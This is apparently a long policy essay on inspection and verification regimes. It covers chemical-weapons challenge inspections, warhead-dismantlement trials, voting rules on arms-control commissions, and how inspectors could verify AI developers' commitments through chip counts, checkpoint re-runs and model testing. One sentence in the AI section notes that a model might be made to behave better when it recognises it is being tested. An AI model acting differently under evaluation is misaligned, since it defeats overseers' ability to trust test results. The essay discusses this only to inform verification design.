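| Within 12 hours of the request | The Council can stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | The director-general tells the inspected state which site the team will visit |
| 12 hours after arrival | The inspected state must have begun recording vehicles that leave the site |
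| 24 hours after arrival | The inspected state must have accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The team must have reached the perimeter, where it can watch the exits and take samples |
| 108 hours after arrival | The team must have access inside |
| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |

The Executive Council has 41 member states. It can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead, so an accused state cannot rely on one powerful ally to block it.

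The two sides may then argue about the perimeter, the line around the area that inspectors will examine. The inspected state can propose its own line, but that line must enclose the whole requested area. If they have not agreed within 72 hours of the team's arrival at the location, the inspected state's line becomes final, so a host that refuses to agree can delay the inspection but cannot shrink the area.

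While the inspectors and the host argue, the inspectors can photograph departing vehicles and look inside them, although the host may limit what they see. They may not search people or private cars. They can also take air, soil and waste-water samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

Inside the site, the inspectors and the host negotiate managed access. The host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it shields is unrelated to the suspected breach. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let an inspector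 look into a room from the doorway.

The requesting state can send an observer, but no citizen of that state may serve on the inspection team. The observer can contact their government, receives reports of the team's findings and can make recommendations, which the team may reject. The inspected state decides how much of the site the observer sees and can refuse to admit the observer, but the final report must record the refusal.

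The inspected state sees a draft of that report within 20 days and can mark confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's staff decide whether to remove it. The report must also assess how much access the team received and how far this allowed it to do its job, so the state cannot obstruct the team and then present a report with no findings as proof of innocence.

A government that receives the minimum notice and uses every delay has five days to prepare before inspectors enter. That is enough time to remove documents and small equipment, much as Iraq emptied its presidential sites before diplomats arrived. Bulk chemicals are harder to move past a watched gate, and contamination is harder to remove. The deadlines are much shorter at declared industrial plants, where the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and the briefing before entry may last no more than three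 hours. According to a study by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, inspectors are unlikely to find a "smoking gun". They are more likely to return with anomalies that members must interpret.

### Why nobody has requested one

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reported that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. As of early December 2026, there was still no public report of a request.

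Lack of suspicion cannot be the reason. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, sets out Britain's accusations that Russia used a nerve agent in Britain in 2018 and toxic chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine. Britain also asked members to support an independent OPCW investigation to identify who was responsible for the attacks in Ukraine.

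Governments have usually had the easier option of inviting experts to take samples on their own territory after an attack, which requires nothing from the suspect. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain, Germany and Malaysia over the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals. Such a mission can identify the chemical used but cannot search the plant that made it.

A challenge inspection also carries risks for the accuser. The accuser must supply information to support its suspicion, which may reveal an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim vindication. The Council then reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, considers charging it some of the cost. Even a government that is right about a breach has reason to hesitate, because the violator may have removed the evidence before the inspectors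 arrive.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states do not use challenge inspections when the violator's patron is a great power. They want an AI treaty to let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. The OPCW has no such trigger. Its staff cannot open an investigation themselves, and only member states can act (OPCW, 2025).

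*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018, after Syrian helicopters attacked the town of Douma and killed about 43 people. The allies responded with air strikes instead. Russia alone could not have blocked the request in the Council. Syria might still have refused entry or emptied the site, but a refusal would have been useful evidence, and the allies could still have struck later. The request would have been worth making, though an inspection might well have found nothing.

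Inspections would also be slow to start in some countries. By May 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies for them. The OPCW warned that such gaps could seriously affect a prompt response. They would not stop a country determined to request an inspection, however, since the request must name a point of entry anyway.

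### What American law withholds

When Congress put the treaty into U.S. law in 1998, it let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The treaty gives states much less discretion. They may protect secrets during a challenge inspection, but they must permit the inspection and may not use national security to conceal a breach.

Congress also banned the OPCW from sending samples abroad for analysis, according to the U.S. Code. The OPCW can bring a portable laboratory to the site, but if the result is ambiguous, it cannot ask one of its approved laboratories in another country to check. A suspicious government would have to trust a field test or a laboratory in the United States. The plant's owner also decides who takes the sample.

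Other provisions matter less than they seem to. Inspectors may not examine research, financial, pricing or personnel data "unless required by the Convention", so they can still see such records where the treaty requires it. An FBI agent must accompany each team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. No court can review a president's decision to reject an inspector.

If a site's owner refuses a challenge inspection, the U.S. government must obtain a criminal search warrant. A judge must find probable cause, based partly on evidence from the requesting state. This protects American companies from unreasonable searches, and the treaty allows for constitutional limits on searches. But it gives the requesting state another reason to fear for its sources, and getting a warrant could take longer than the treaty's 108 hours.

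### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Managed access is hardest when every detail of the inspected object is secret, as with a nuclear warhead. The NPT forbids its nuclear-armed members to help others make a bomb, and letting a foreign inspector study a real warhead would come close to doing so. But countries without nuclear weapons want to know whether the nuclear powers are dismantling theirs.

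In 2007 Britain and Norway began to study how a country without nuclear weapons could check the dismantlement of a nuclear bomb. They swapped roles, with Norway playing Torland, a nuclear power with ten remaining "Odin" bombs, and Britain playing Luvania, whose inspectors had to follow one of the bombs through dismantlement. The bomb was a mock-up containing radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so neither team could leak a real design. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes a preparatory visit in December 2008 and the main exercise in June 2009, with VERTIC as an independent observer.

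The inspectors worked under tight limits. They surrendered their phones and watches, notionally changed into clothes from the host and wrote on numbered pads that the host read afterwards. The host supplied all the equipment in the secure area, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The check then went roughly like this:

1. The inspectors swept the empty work area for gamma rays and neutrons, to make sure it held no hidden radioactive material, and then had it sealed.
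2. The host brought in a closed container that it said held the bomb, and a measuring device confirmed the expected radiation.
3. The host took the bomb apart in stages over several days. After each stage it presented a closed container that it said held the pit, the bomb's nuclear core, and the device checked this one too.
4. Ordinary detectors confirmed that the other containers held nothing radioactive, so that nobody could carry the core out in one of them.
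5. The inspectors sealed the pit's container, swept the area again at the end and followed the container to a monitored store.

To stop the host from swapping seals, the inspectors put glitter glue on each one and photographed the random pattern. They later compared the photographs on their own computers, in an office outside the secure area.

The measuring device was an information barrier, which takes a secret measurement and reveals almost nothing except whether it meets an agreed test. A germanium detector recorded the energies of gamma rays coming from the container, and software compared them with those of the material the host had declared. A green light meant the material was there, and a red light meant there was too little of it or none. The device then deleted the data, because a full gamma-ray spectrum could help someone work out what a real weapon contains.

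The device shows so little that neither side can judge it by its output. An inspector who sees a green light cannot tell whether the container holds the right material or the host has rigged the device to show green. The host, in turn, worries that the device secretly stores or transmits the measurement. Britain and Norway therefore designed it together, and each built one prototype from standard commercial parts. Inspectors could ask the host to replace any module before use and then examine the removed one. Even after a measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

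The device worked all four times the inspectors used it. They reported high confidence that the object Torland had declared as an Odin bomb had gone through the declared process. Torland was satisfied that it had revealed no secrets.

The inspectors could not confirm that the object had been an Odin bomb. A green light showed that the declared material was present, but a fake bomb could contain that material too. Serial numbers and documents from the host helped a little. The two governments called this the initialization problem and left it unsolved, so a country could in theory dismantle convincing fakes under perfect supervision and keep its real warheads.

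The exercise also exposed ordinary weaknesses. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. Covered tools could have hidden a shielded container, but the inspectors could not seal the tools because the host needed them for the work. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised. The teams only pretended to authenticate the host's equipment, which would be one of the hardest parts of a real inspection.

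Both teams remained highly confident despite these gaps, and relations between them grew friendlier as the work went on, so their confidence is weak evidence that the method would catch a cheat. Confidence was also easily disrupted in an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. The British and Norwegian researchers later studied confidence itself, alongside managed access and information barriers, as Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that a four-country partnership continued the work with real inspectors and hosts, and held an exercise called LETTERPRESS at a British air base in 2017.

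### Does any restriction make inspection worthless?

A sceptic can generalise from the four closed sites and argue that a restricted inspection is worse than none. On this view, a cheat knows where inspectors cannot look and will put the illegal work there. The inspectors will then find nothing, and their clean report will reassure people who ought to be worried.

Inspectors can often learn something about what the host is shielding, contrary to the objection. The British inspectors never saw inside the Odin bomb, but they could follow its radioactive core from one container to the next. Waste water from a chemical plant that inspectors cannot enter can reveal what the plant makes. A limit on where inspectors go or which instruments they use is tolerable if another method can test the same claim. The initialization problem is therefore more serious than a covered control panel, because the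 panel is irrelevant to the claim, while nobody had a second way to establish that the bomb was real.

A host may also refuse every alternative. How strongly that suggests cheating depends on how often honest hosts refuse too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members see a 10% chance that a host is cheating. If cheating hosts refuse all alternatives 60% of the time and honest hosts only 5%, a refusal raises the chance of cheating to 57%. If honest hosts refuse half the time, it rises only to 12%.

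Broad exemptions therefore do harm even when the state that holds them is honest. If an American president used the national security exception to protect a legitimate secret, a guilty government could cite the precedent to make its own refusal look less suspicious. A better rule would let hosts protect almost anything if they offered another way to check it, and would require inspectors to report any refusal. The chemical weapons treaty comes close to this, although no state has ever used its challenge procedure.

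The sceptic's objection does apply to the IAEA's inspections in Iraq before 1991. Inspectors did not ask to see Iraq's undeclared sites, so Iraq seldom had to raise suspicion by refusing access.

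## Who decides what the findings mean: votes, vetoes and deadlock

A refused inspection may raise suspicion, but members still have to decide what to do about it. They face three decisions: whether to open an inspection, whether to declare a breach and whether to punish it. A member may have an equal say in one of these and none in another. For example, any member of the chemical weapons treaty can demand a challenge inspection, but any of five governments can veto UN sanctions on a violator, and most members of the treaty have no vote on those sanctions.

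### Korea: two members from each side

The armistice that halted the Korean War in July 1953 banned both sides from reinforcing their armies. They could replace soldiers and weapons one for one, but only through five named entry points on each side. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission checked what passed through them. The UN Command, the American-led force that had defended South Korea, nominated Sweden and Switzerland as members. North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, which were Soviet allies but counted as neutral because their troops had not fought in the war.

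The *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (1953), reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, gave the accused side half the votes at every stage. Either side could request an inspection where it suspected a violation, but a commission had to send the team, and two pairs of countries each supplied half the officers. Officers who disagreed with their team could report separately, but the armistice classed these reports as "information only". A second commission, with five officers from each side and no chairman, then had to determine whether a violation had occurred. Each commander was responsible for punishing his own troops.

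The four members deadlocked within weeks, as Jonsson recounts in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (2006). In August 1953 North Korea and China asked for an investigation of three prison camps in the South, where they said the UN Command had obstructed the North Korean Red Cross. The members could not agree on the outcome and sent no joint report.

In October the UN Command asked for a team to visit Uiju airfield in the North, because it had intelligence that jet fighters had arrived there in containers after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members at first refused to send one. When the team finally went, it inspected the airfield but not the surrounding area, and found no containers. The Swiss member wanted to know when the fighters at the base had arrived, but the base commander would not show him the flight records. The Czechoslovak member proposed reporting that the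 aircraft had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland rejected this, and again no report went out. The equal division of votes had prevented a possible finding of breach, as well as a report clearing the North that the evidence did not support.

A tie-breaking vote would have been of limited help, because the fixed teams in the North had little to inspect. Traffic avoided their posts. At Sinuiju in November 1953, the head of the Swedish delegation, Sven Grafström, saw boxes of apples and some scrap metal. At Manpo, the inspectors checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched North Korea's figures exactly. But the inspectors had to give two hours' notice and could not see original documents. Grafström thought effective control would take about a hundred inspection sites on each side. From April 1954, the UN Command imposed similar restrictions in the South.

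The fixed teams shrank from five to three on each side in August 1955, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1956). Sweden and Switzerland then proposed withdrawing the rest to the demilitarized zone between the armies, and the communist side countered by offering to keep one on each side. On 31 May 1956 the American general Robert Gard announced that the UN Command was suspending the commission's work in the South. He complained that the North had filed 162 reports on weapons, none of which mentioned aircraft, while his own command had filed 1,969. The North offered to withdraw the teams temporarily if it could still occasionally send inspectors south. Gard refused, according to *Expulsion in Korea*, a news report in the Papers Past archive. By 12 June all the teams were back in the demilitarized zone.

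Gard did not mention the limits his own side had placed on inspectors. The UN Command also wanted to bring modern weapons into South Korea, and in June 1957 it suspended the armistice's ban on them, a month after Washington announced it would send atomic warheads. Jonsson considers the 1956 suspension of inspections a violation of the armistice, which could not be amended without both sides' agreement. The deadlock was real, but it also gave the UN Command a convenient reason to end inspections that obstructed its plans.

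### Indochina: India holds the balance

In July 1954 negotiators in Geneva ended the war between France and the Vietnamese communists, temporarily divided Vietnam into two zones, and restricted new troops and weapons. They appointed three countries as supervisors: Canada, a Western ally; Poland, a Soviet ally; and India, which belonged to neither camp and served as chair.

Two votes were enough for an ordinary recommendation, according to the text of the agreement in the "World and Japan" Database (1954). India's advantage under this rule can be measured by its voting power, which is the share of cases in which changing a member's vote would change the result. If the members vote independently, each has a voting power of 50%, because the other two split in two of the four ways they can vote. If Canada and Poland always oppose each other, India's voting power rises to 100%. Canada and Poland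 keep 50% each, since each wins whenever India joins it.

The negotiators removed this advantage by requiring unanimity on the questions most likely to restart the war, such as one side's refusal to move its forces or an incursion into the other's zone. Time's *Terms of Surrender* pointed out that any member could therefore block action. If Canada and Poland always disagreed, India's vote could not settle the matter. Unlike in Korea, however, a commission deadlocked on these questions had to send a majority report and at least one minority report to the governments that had met at Geneva.

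The commission issued its most important finding in a report in June 1962. India and Canada concluded that North Vietnam had sent men and weapons to support the fighting in the South. They also found that South Vietnam had broken the agreement by accepting growing American military aid. Poland dissented, and India wrote a rebuttal, which the United States published along with the report, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*.

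Neither North nor South Vietnam changed its conduct. South Vietnam had refused to let the commission inspect since December 1961. Britain and the Soviet Union had chaired the Geneva conference, so they were the obvious governments to press both sides to cooperate. A minister told Parliament on 18 July 1962 that Britain had proposed a joint appeal but the Soviet government had not responded (Hansard). India's vote could decide what the commission reported, but enforcement still required agreement between two rival governments.

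A member with the deciding vote also has interests of its own. Thakur's *Peacekeeping and foreign policy* (1980) compares the delegations' votes with their countries' foreign policies and treats 1959 to 1962, when India and China were in violent conflict, as a separate period. In 1963 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, spoke of the Indians with contempt when he met a Polish delegate. By 1972 South Vietnam was angry with India too, because India had opened a full embassy in Hanoi but kept only a consulate in Saigon. Both Vietnamese governments had reason to wonder whether India was judging the evidence or pursuing its own diplomacy.

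### The Iran deal: five votes out of eight

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a Joint Commission with eight voting members: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, the European Union, Russia, China and Iran. For 15 years it was to oversee the IAEA's requests to inspect undeclared sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*. A dispute over access had to end within 24 days:

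1. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days from the agency's request to agree on access or another way to resolve its concerns.
2. If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to consider the dispute. Five votes were enough to decide what Iran should do.
3. Iran then had three days to do it.

The Carnegie Endowment noted that the commission would formally "advise" Iran on the necessary means, but Iran was supposed to carry them out. If Iran refused, another member could begin the process of restoring UN sanctions. Critics objected that Iran could empty a small workshop in 24 days, though it probably could not remove every trace of uranium.

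Each member had one vote, but equal votes gave equal power only if members voted independently. A member's vote changed the result when exactly four of the other seven voted yes. This happens in 35 of their 128 possible combinations of votes, so each member had a voting power of 27%. But the United States, the three European countries and the EU had five votes between them, and NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, pointed out that they could settle a dispute by voting as a bloc. The votes of Iran, Russia and China would then not affect the result.

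The United States left the deal in May 2018. The threshold stayed at five, so the remaining Western members needed a vote from Russia, China or Iran:

| Members and voting pattern | Voting power of the Western members | Voting power of Iran, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|
| Eight members, all independent | 27% each | 27% each |
| Eight members, Western five together | 100% as a bloc | 0% each |
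| Seven members, all independent | 23% each | 23% each |
| Seven members, Western four together | 88% as a bloc | 13% each |

The last row still overstates the Western members' voting power because it treats Iran, Russia and China as independent. Iran was unlikely to vote to open its own sites, and if Russia and China also supported Iran, the West could not win a vote. When the United States left, its allies lost the majority that had let the Western members outvote everyone else.

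There is no public record of the Joint Commission voting on an access dispute. In early 2020 Iran refused to let the IAEA visit two old sites, and the agency took the matter to its own board instead. Iran admitted inspectors that August and September, after months of argument. In February 2021 it stopped applying the deal's extra inspection measures, including the Additional Protocol. After that, the 24-day procedure had little practical value, whatever the balance of votes.

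### The board that declares and the council that punishes

The IAEA's board of governors has 35 seats, and most of the agency's members are not on it at any given time. The full membership elects 22 of the governing countries, with a share for each region. The outgoing board fills the other seats, in practice 13. It first chooses the ten countries it considers most advanced in nuclear technology, including uranium production, and then adds the most advanced country from each region that those ten leave out. Countries with large nuclear industries therefore sit on the board almost permanently. They include the five nuclear-weapon states, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts from the inspections whose results the board judges.

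Every country on the IAEA board has one vote, and none has a veto. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined the bombing. The board did not report the breach to the UN Security Council until September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

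Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution* (2026) reports that an Iranian spokesman blamed the alleged non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks help explain why Iran closed its bombed sites, but the board's original finding came before them and concerned much older evidence. Khaleej Times (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador in Vienna also called the resolution a "political tool". The United States, which was at war with Iran, sponsored it with three European governments. That is a good reason to check the evidence behind the resolution, but the uranium traces do not depend on who proposed it.

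A referral moves the case from a board without vetoes to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have them. A substantive resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no vote against from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. If all fifteen members voted yes or no independently, each permanent member would have a voting power of about 5.2%, against 0.5% for each elected member. Both figures are low because most combinations of votes fail to pass a resolution, but a permanent member has about ten times the power of an elected one. The calculation leaves out abstentions, which permanent members often use to let a resolution through without supporting it.

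The veto does not matter when the five permanent members of the Security Council agree. After the IAEA's board reported Iran in 2006, all five voted for sanctions that December. By 2015 the negotiators of the nuclear deal thought the five might not agree again, so they arranged for sanctions to return 30 days after a member of the deal complained that Iran was seriously violating it, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any one permanent member could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back.

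Only members of the deal could use this procedure, known as snapback. When the United States tried to use it in 2020, most of the Council replied that it had given up the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany succeeded in 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, saying that the resolution behind the deal had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the old sanctions had ended with it.

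Snapback had prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but vetoes could still block their enforcement. Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’* reports that the Council could not agree on a chair for its Iran sanctions committee, so the committee could not meet. The UN secretary-general proposed experts to monitor violations, but they were never approved, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the expert panel's mandate anyway. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution.

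The veto does not apply to procedural votes. When Russia and China opposed a meeting on the IAEA's referral in October, they lost by the same 11 to 2, the Iranian newspaper *Kayhan* (2026) reported. They could not prevent the Council from discussing Iran, but they could still veto any new measures. The General Assembly also met to debate the September veto but had no power to overturn it.

The United States wants to set up a panel outside the UN to monitor sanctions on Iran, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). No permanent member of the Security Council could veto such a panel, but Iran's allies would not sit on it, so Iran could dismiss its findings more easily than those of a UN panel.

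### Inspectors' access to Iran since 2025

None of these votes has reopened Iran's main nuclear sites to inspectors. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025 under a law its parliament had passed. A second war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities. In June 2026, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said that a preliminary US-Iran agreement required access for inspectors. But Iran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

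Before the 2025 attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, to the weapons-grade level of about 90%. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but does not know how much survives in total. The three enrichment plants that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged are among the most important places to look.

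Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi asked for immediate access to the remaining sites at the Security Council's October meeting. By November the agency was proposing "incremental steps" toward the inspectors' return. It also wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. This is weaker than a finding that Iran has diverted uranium. Without access, the agency cannot establish whether Iran has moved the material.

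### The chemical weapons vote of 2018

Governments can sometimes take a decision away from a deadlocked body. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint team with the OPCW to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In late 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. The OPCW's own investigators could still establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but they had no mandate to identify who was responsible.

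Britain and its allies took the question to a special session of the OPCW's full membership, where decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast and no country has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia objected that assigning blame was a matter for the Security Council. But Russia had just used its veto there to end the previous investigation, so accepting that argument would have left nobody to identify those responsible.

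The new investigators first blamed the Syrian air force in April 2020, for three attacks in 2017, and in 2023 they also blamed it for the attack on Douma. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. The members could not impose economic sanctions on behalf of the UN or order arrests. The 2018 vote had separated decisions about blame from decisions about punishment, but Russia could still veto such punishments.

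The investigation did not persuade everyone. Two former OPCW inspectors had disputed the organisation's earlier conclusion that chlorine had probably been used at Douma, and Russia promoted their objections. The OPCW replied that neither man had seen all the evidence. A two-thirds majority can authorise an investigation, but states that voted against it can still reject the results.

### Which mistakes each voting rule invites

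A decision rule can fail by blocking a true finding or by approving a false one. In a hypothetical commission of three, each member is a judge, an accuser or a defender. Judges weigh the evidence and reach the right answer 80% of the time, independently of one another. Accusers always vote to declare a breach, and defenders never do.

| Members | True breaches declared by majority | False accusations upheld by majority | True breaches declared unanimously | False accusations upheld unanimously |
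|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges | 90% | 10% | 51% | 1% |
| One accuser, one defender, one judge | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Two accusers, one judge | 100% | 100% | 80% | 20% |

With three judges, requiring unanimity almost eliminates false findings but misses about half of the real violations. If one member always defends the accused, unanimity misses every violation, however strong the evidence, and so does the two-against-two arrangement used in Korea. Majority voting is then only as reliable as the member in the middle, as in Vietnam. If accusers have a majority, the evidence no longer affects the outcome.

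Examples of blocked findings are easier to find in these cases than examples of false findings that a majority pushed through. Korea's commission never reported on Uiju, and the Allied Control Council in Germany, which also needed unanimity, had no joint answer to complaints about disarmament. The closest example of a false finding by a majority is the unlawful dismissal of José Bustani, which OPCW members voted for in 2002. But false findings are also harder to recognise, because the majority that makes them usually controls the official account.

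The three decisions need different rules because mistakes in some do more harm than in others. An unnecessary inspection wastes some money and may expose a secret, so one member or the inspectors should be able to start one. A false declaration of breach can be used to justify sanctions or even war, so declaring a breach should need support from outside the accuser's bloc, but not from the accused or all of its allies. When a vote fails, the inspectors' evidence and the members' reasons should still reach everyone, as the Geneva negotiators required for the gravest disputes in Vietnam. A veto over punishment does less damage if it cannot also suppress the finding, because governments that accept the evidence can still impose their own sanctions.

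## What inspectors would need to see to check an AI developer's commitments

At Votkinsk, American inspectors could settle the main question by measuring the second stage of a missile. AI developers make many kinds of commitments, and no single measurement would check them all. Inspectors would need different evidence to check a promise to test a model before release than to check a promise to limit the computing power used to train it.

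| Commitment | Example | Best evidence | Who holds it | Access an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Test every model for dangerous abilities before release | Dated test records, and proof that the tested model is the released one | The developer and any outside testers | Test logs, model files and the staff who ran the tests |
| Quantity | Keep a training run below a set amount of computing | Chip counts, job logs, power readings | The developer, cloud companies, chip makers and electricity suppliers | Data centres and records of what the chips did |
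| Research limit | Restrict the use of AI in developing its successors | Logs of internal model use, research code, training data | The developer alone | The company's most closely guarded systems |
| Model behaviour | The model refuses to help build a biological weapon | Its answers to people who try hard to defeat its safeguards | Anyone, for a public model, but only the developer for an internal one | The model itself, ideally with permission to retrain it |

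### Four kinds of promise

To check a company's promise to test a model before release, an inspector needs a dated test report and evidence of which model the company tested. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers often change a model between outside testing and release. Inspectors could detect such changes with a hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. If the hash at testing matches the hash at release, the models are identical. Inspectors would also need to know that the company calculated both hashes from the real files, and Scher and Thiergart expected the secure hardware for this to take one to four years. Until then, inspectors could sit beside the company's staff while they run the tests.

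Security promises are harder to verify. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. An inspector could test a random sample of the repairs, but nobody has a list of the problems Anthropic missed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* asking employees, who would know whether a security rule that affects their daily work is really in force.

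Quantities of computing are the most promising thing to check, because inspectors can count chips. Advanced AI chips are specialised and bulky, whereas data and algorithms take up almost no space and electricity has many other uses. Baker and colleagues therefore concentrate on projects that use thousands of these chips for several months. They leave out smaller projects partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computer users. A company could still build a dangerous model while staying within a computing limit, so checking compliance is useful only if the limit itself is sound.

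Inspectors would need the deepest access to check limits on research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop ever more capable successors with little human help. Anthropic is also trying out its own rule of waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Inspectors could use internal logs to see when the model was ready and which employees or automated agents used it during those two weeks. They would have to judge whether that use was capabilities research, since the model might, for example, fix a bug in a program that serves both safety and capabilities teams.

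*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a broader check in which developers would submit their training code to inspectors, who would look for prohibited new methods. If the rules limited the use of AI-written text, inspectors could also scan the training data for it. These checks would cover only monitored chips, so researchers in a small secret data centre could still make progress and apply it elsewhere.

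Anyone can test a public model without the developer's permission. But such tests miss models that a company uses only internally, and a dishonest company might recognise the tests and make the model behave better during them. Testers can prove a fault by finding a bad answer, but they may get good answers only because they did not ask the right questions. Scher and Thiergart also considered agreements on how models should behave, such as a rule against helping anyone violate a treaty. They estimated that the necessary technology would take "1–100? years".

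### From counting chips to checking their work

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's job into four questions. Did the company do the work it declared? Did that work comply with the rules? Did the known data centres do any undeclared work? Are there any undeclared data centres? A violator will look for the question that inspectors answer worst, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it through that question.

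Scher and Thiergart estimated how long the main methods would take to develop:

| Method | What it can establish | Estimated time, from November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts during site visits | The declared chips are where they should be | Under 1 year |
| Registry of chips | Who owns each chip and where it is | Under 1 year |
| Location checks by hardware | Roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years |
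| Records of computing work | What the operator says the chips did | Under 1 year |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the declared work took place | 1–5 years |
| Secure monitoring hardware in or beside chips | Whether a chip is doing permitted work | 2–5 years |
| Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes | Signs of almost any violation | Under 1 year |

These estimates assumed that governments strongly wanted an agreement. Two years later, the shortest estimated times have passed, but no international body exists to use the methods. Baker and colleagues gave no dates, but they judged that interviews and whistleblowing would need relatively little preparation, and that a determined state could probably defeat the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress.

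A chip count works much like a nuclear inspection. The operator declares its chips, inspectors visit and check a random sample of serial numbers, and cameras watch for removals between visits. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the production line, but millions of older chips are already in use with no central record of their locations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspection of data centres as relatively established and as intrusive only during setup. Even so, seven of the eight proposals for AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) include on-site inspectors, while only four include monitoring features built into chips.

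Hardware could also check a chip's location remotely. Several servers in known places send the chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The reply is trustworthy only if nobody can copy the secret key the chip signs with. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a powerful state.

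To check what the chips did, inspectors would start with the operator's records. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. An inspector could pick a random segment of training between two consecutive checkpoints, repeat the declared work from the earlier one, using the same data, and see whether the result matches the later one. The arithmetic resembles that of random site visits. If 5% of the segments are false, re-running 50 of them gives about a 92% chance of including at least one false segment.

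Even an honest developer's results may not match exactly, because chips round numbers and can add them in a different order each time. Baker and colleagues think developers could remove most such differences, for example by using whole-number arithmetic when running a finished model. A match would show that the declared work took place but not that the chips did nothing else. To check that, inspectors would use compute accounting, adding up the chip-hours they have confirmed and subtracting them from the total available. Developers sometimes repeat calculations to save memory, which complicates the sum. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that the developer counts as 10^25 operations although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors would have to establish that the extra operations were repeats rather than part of another project.

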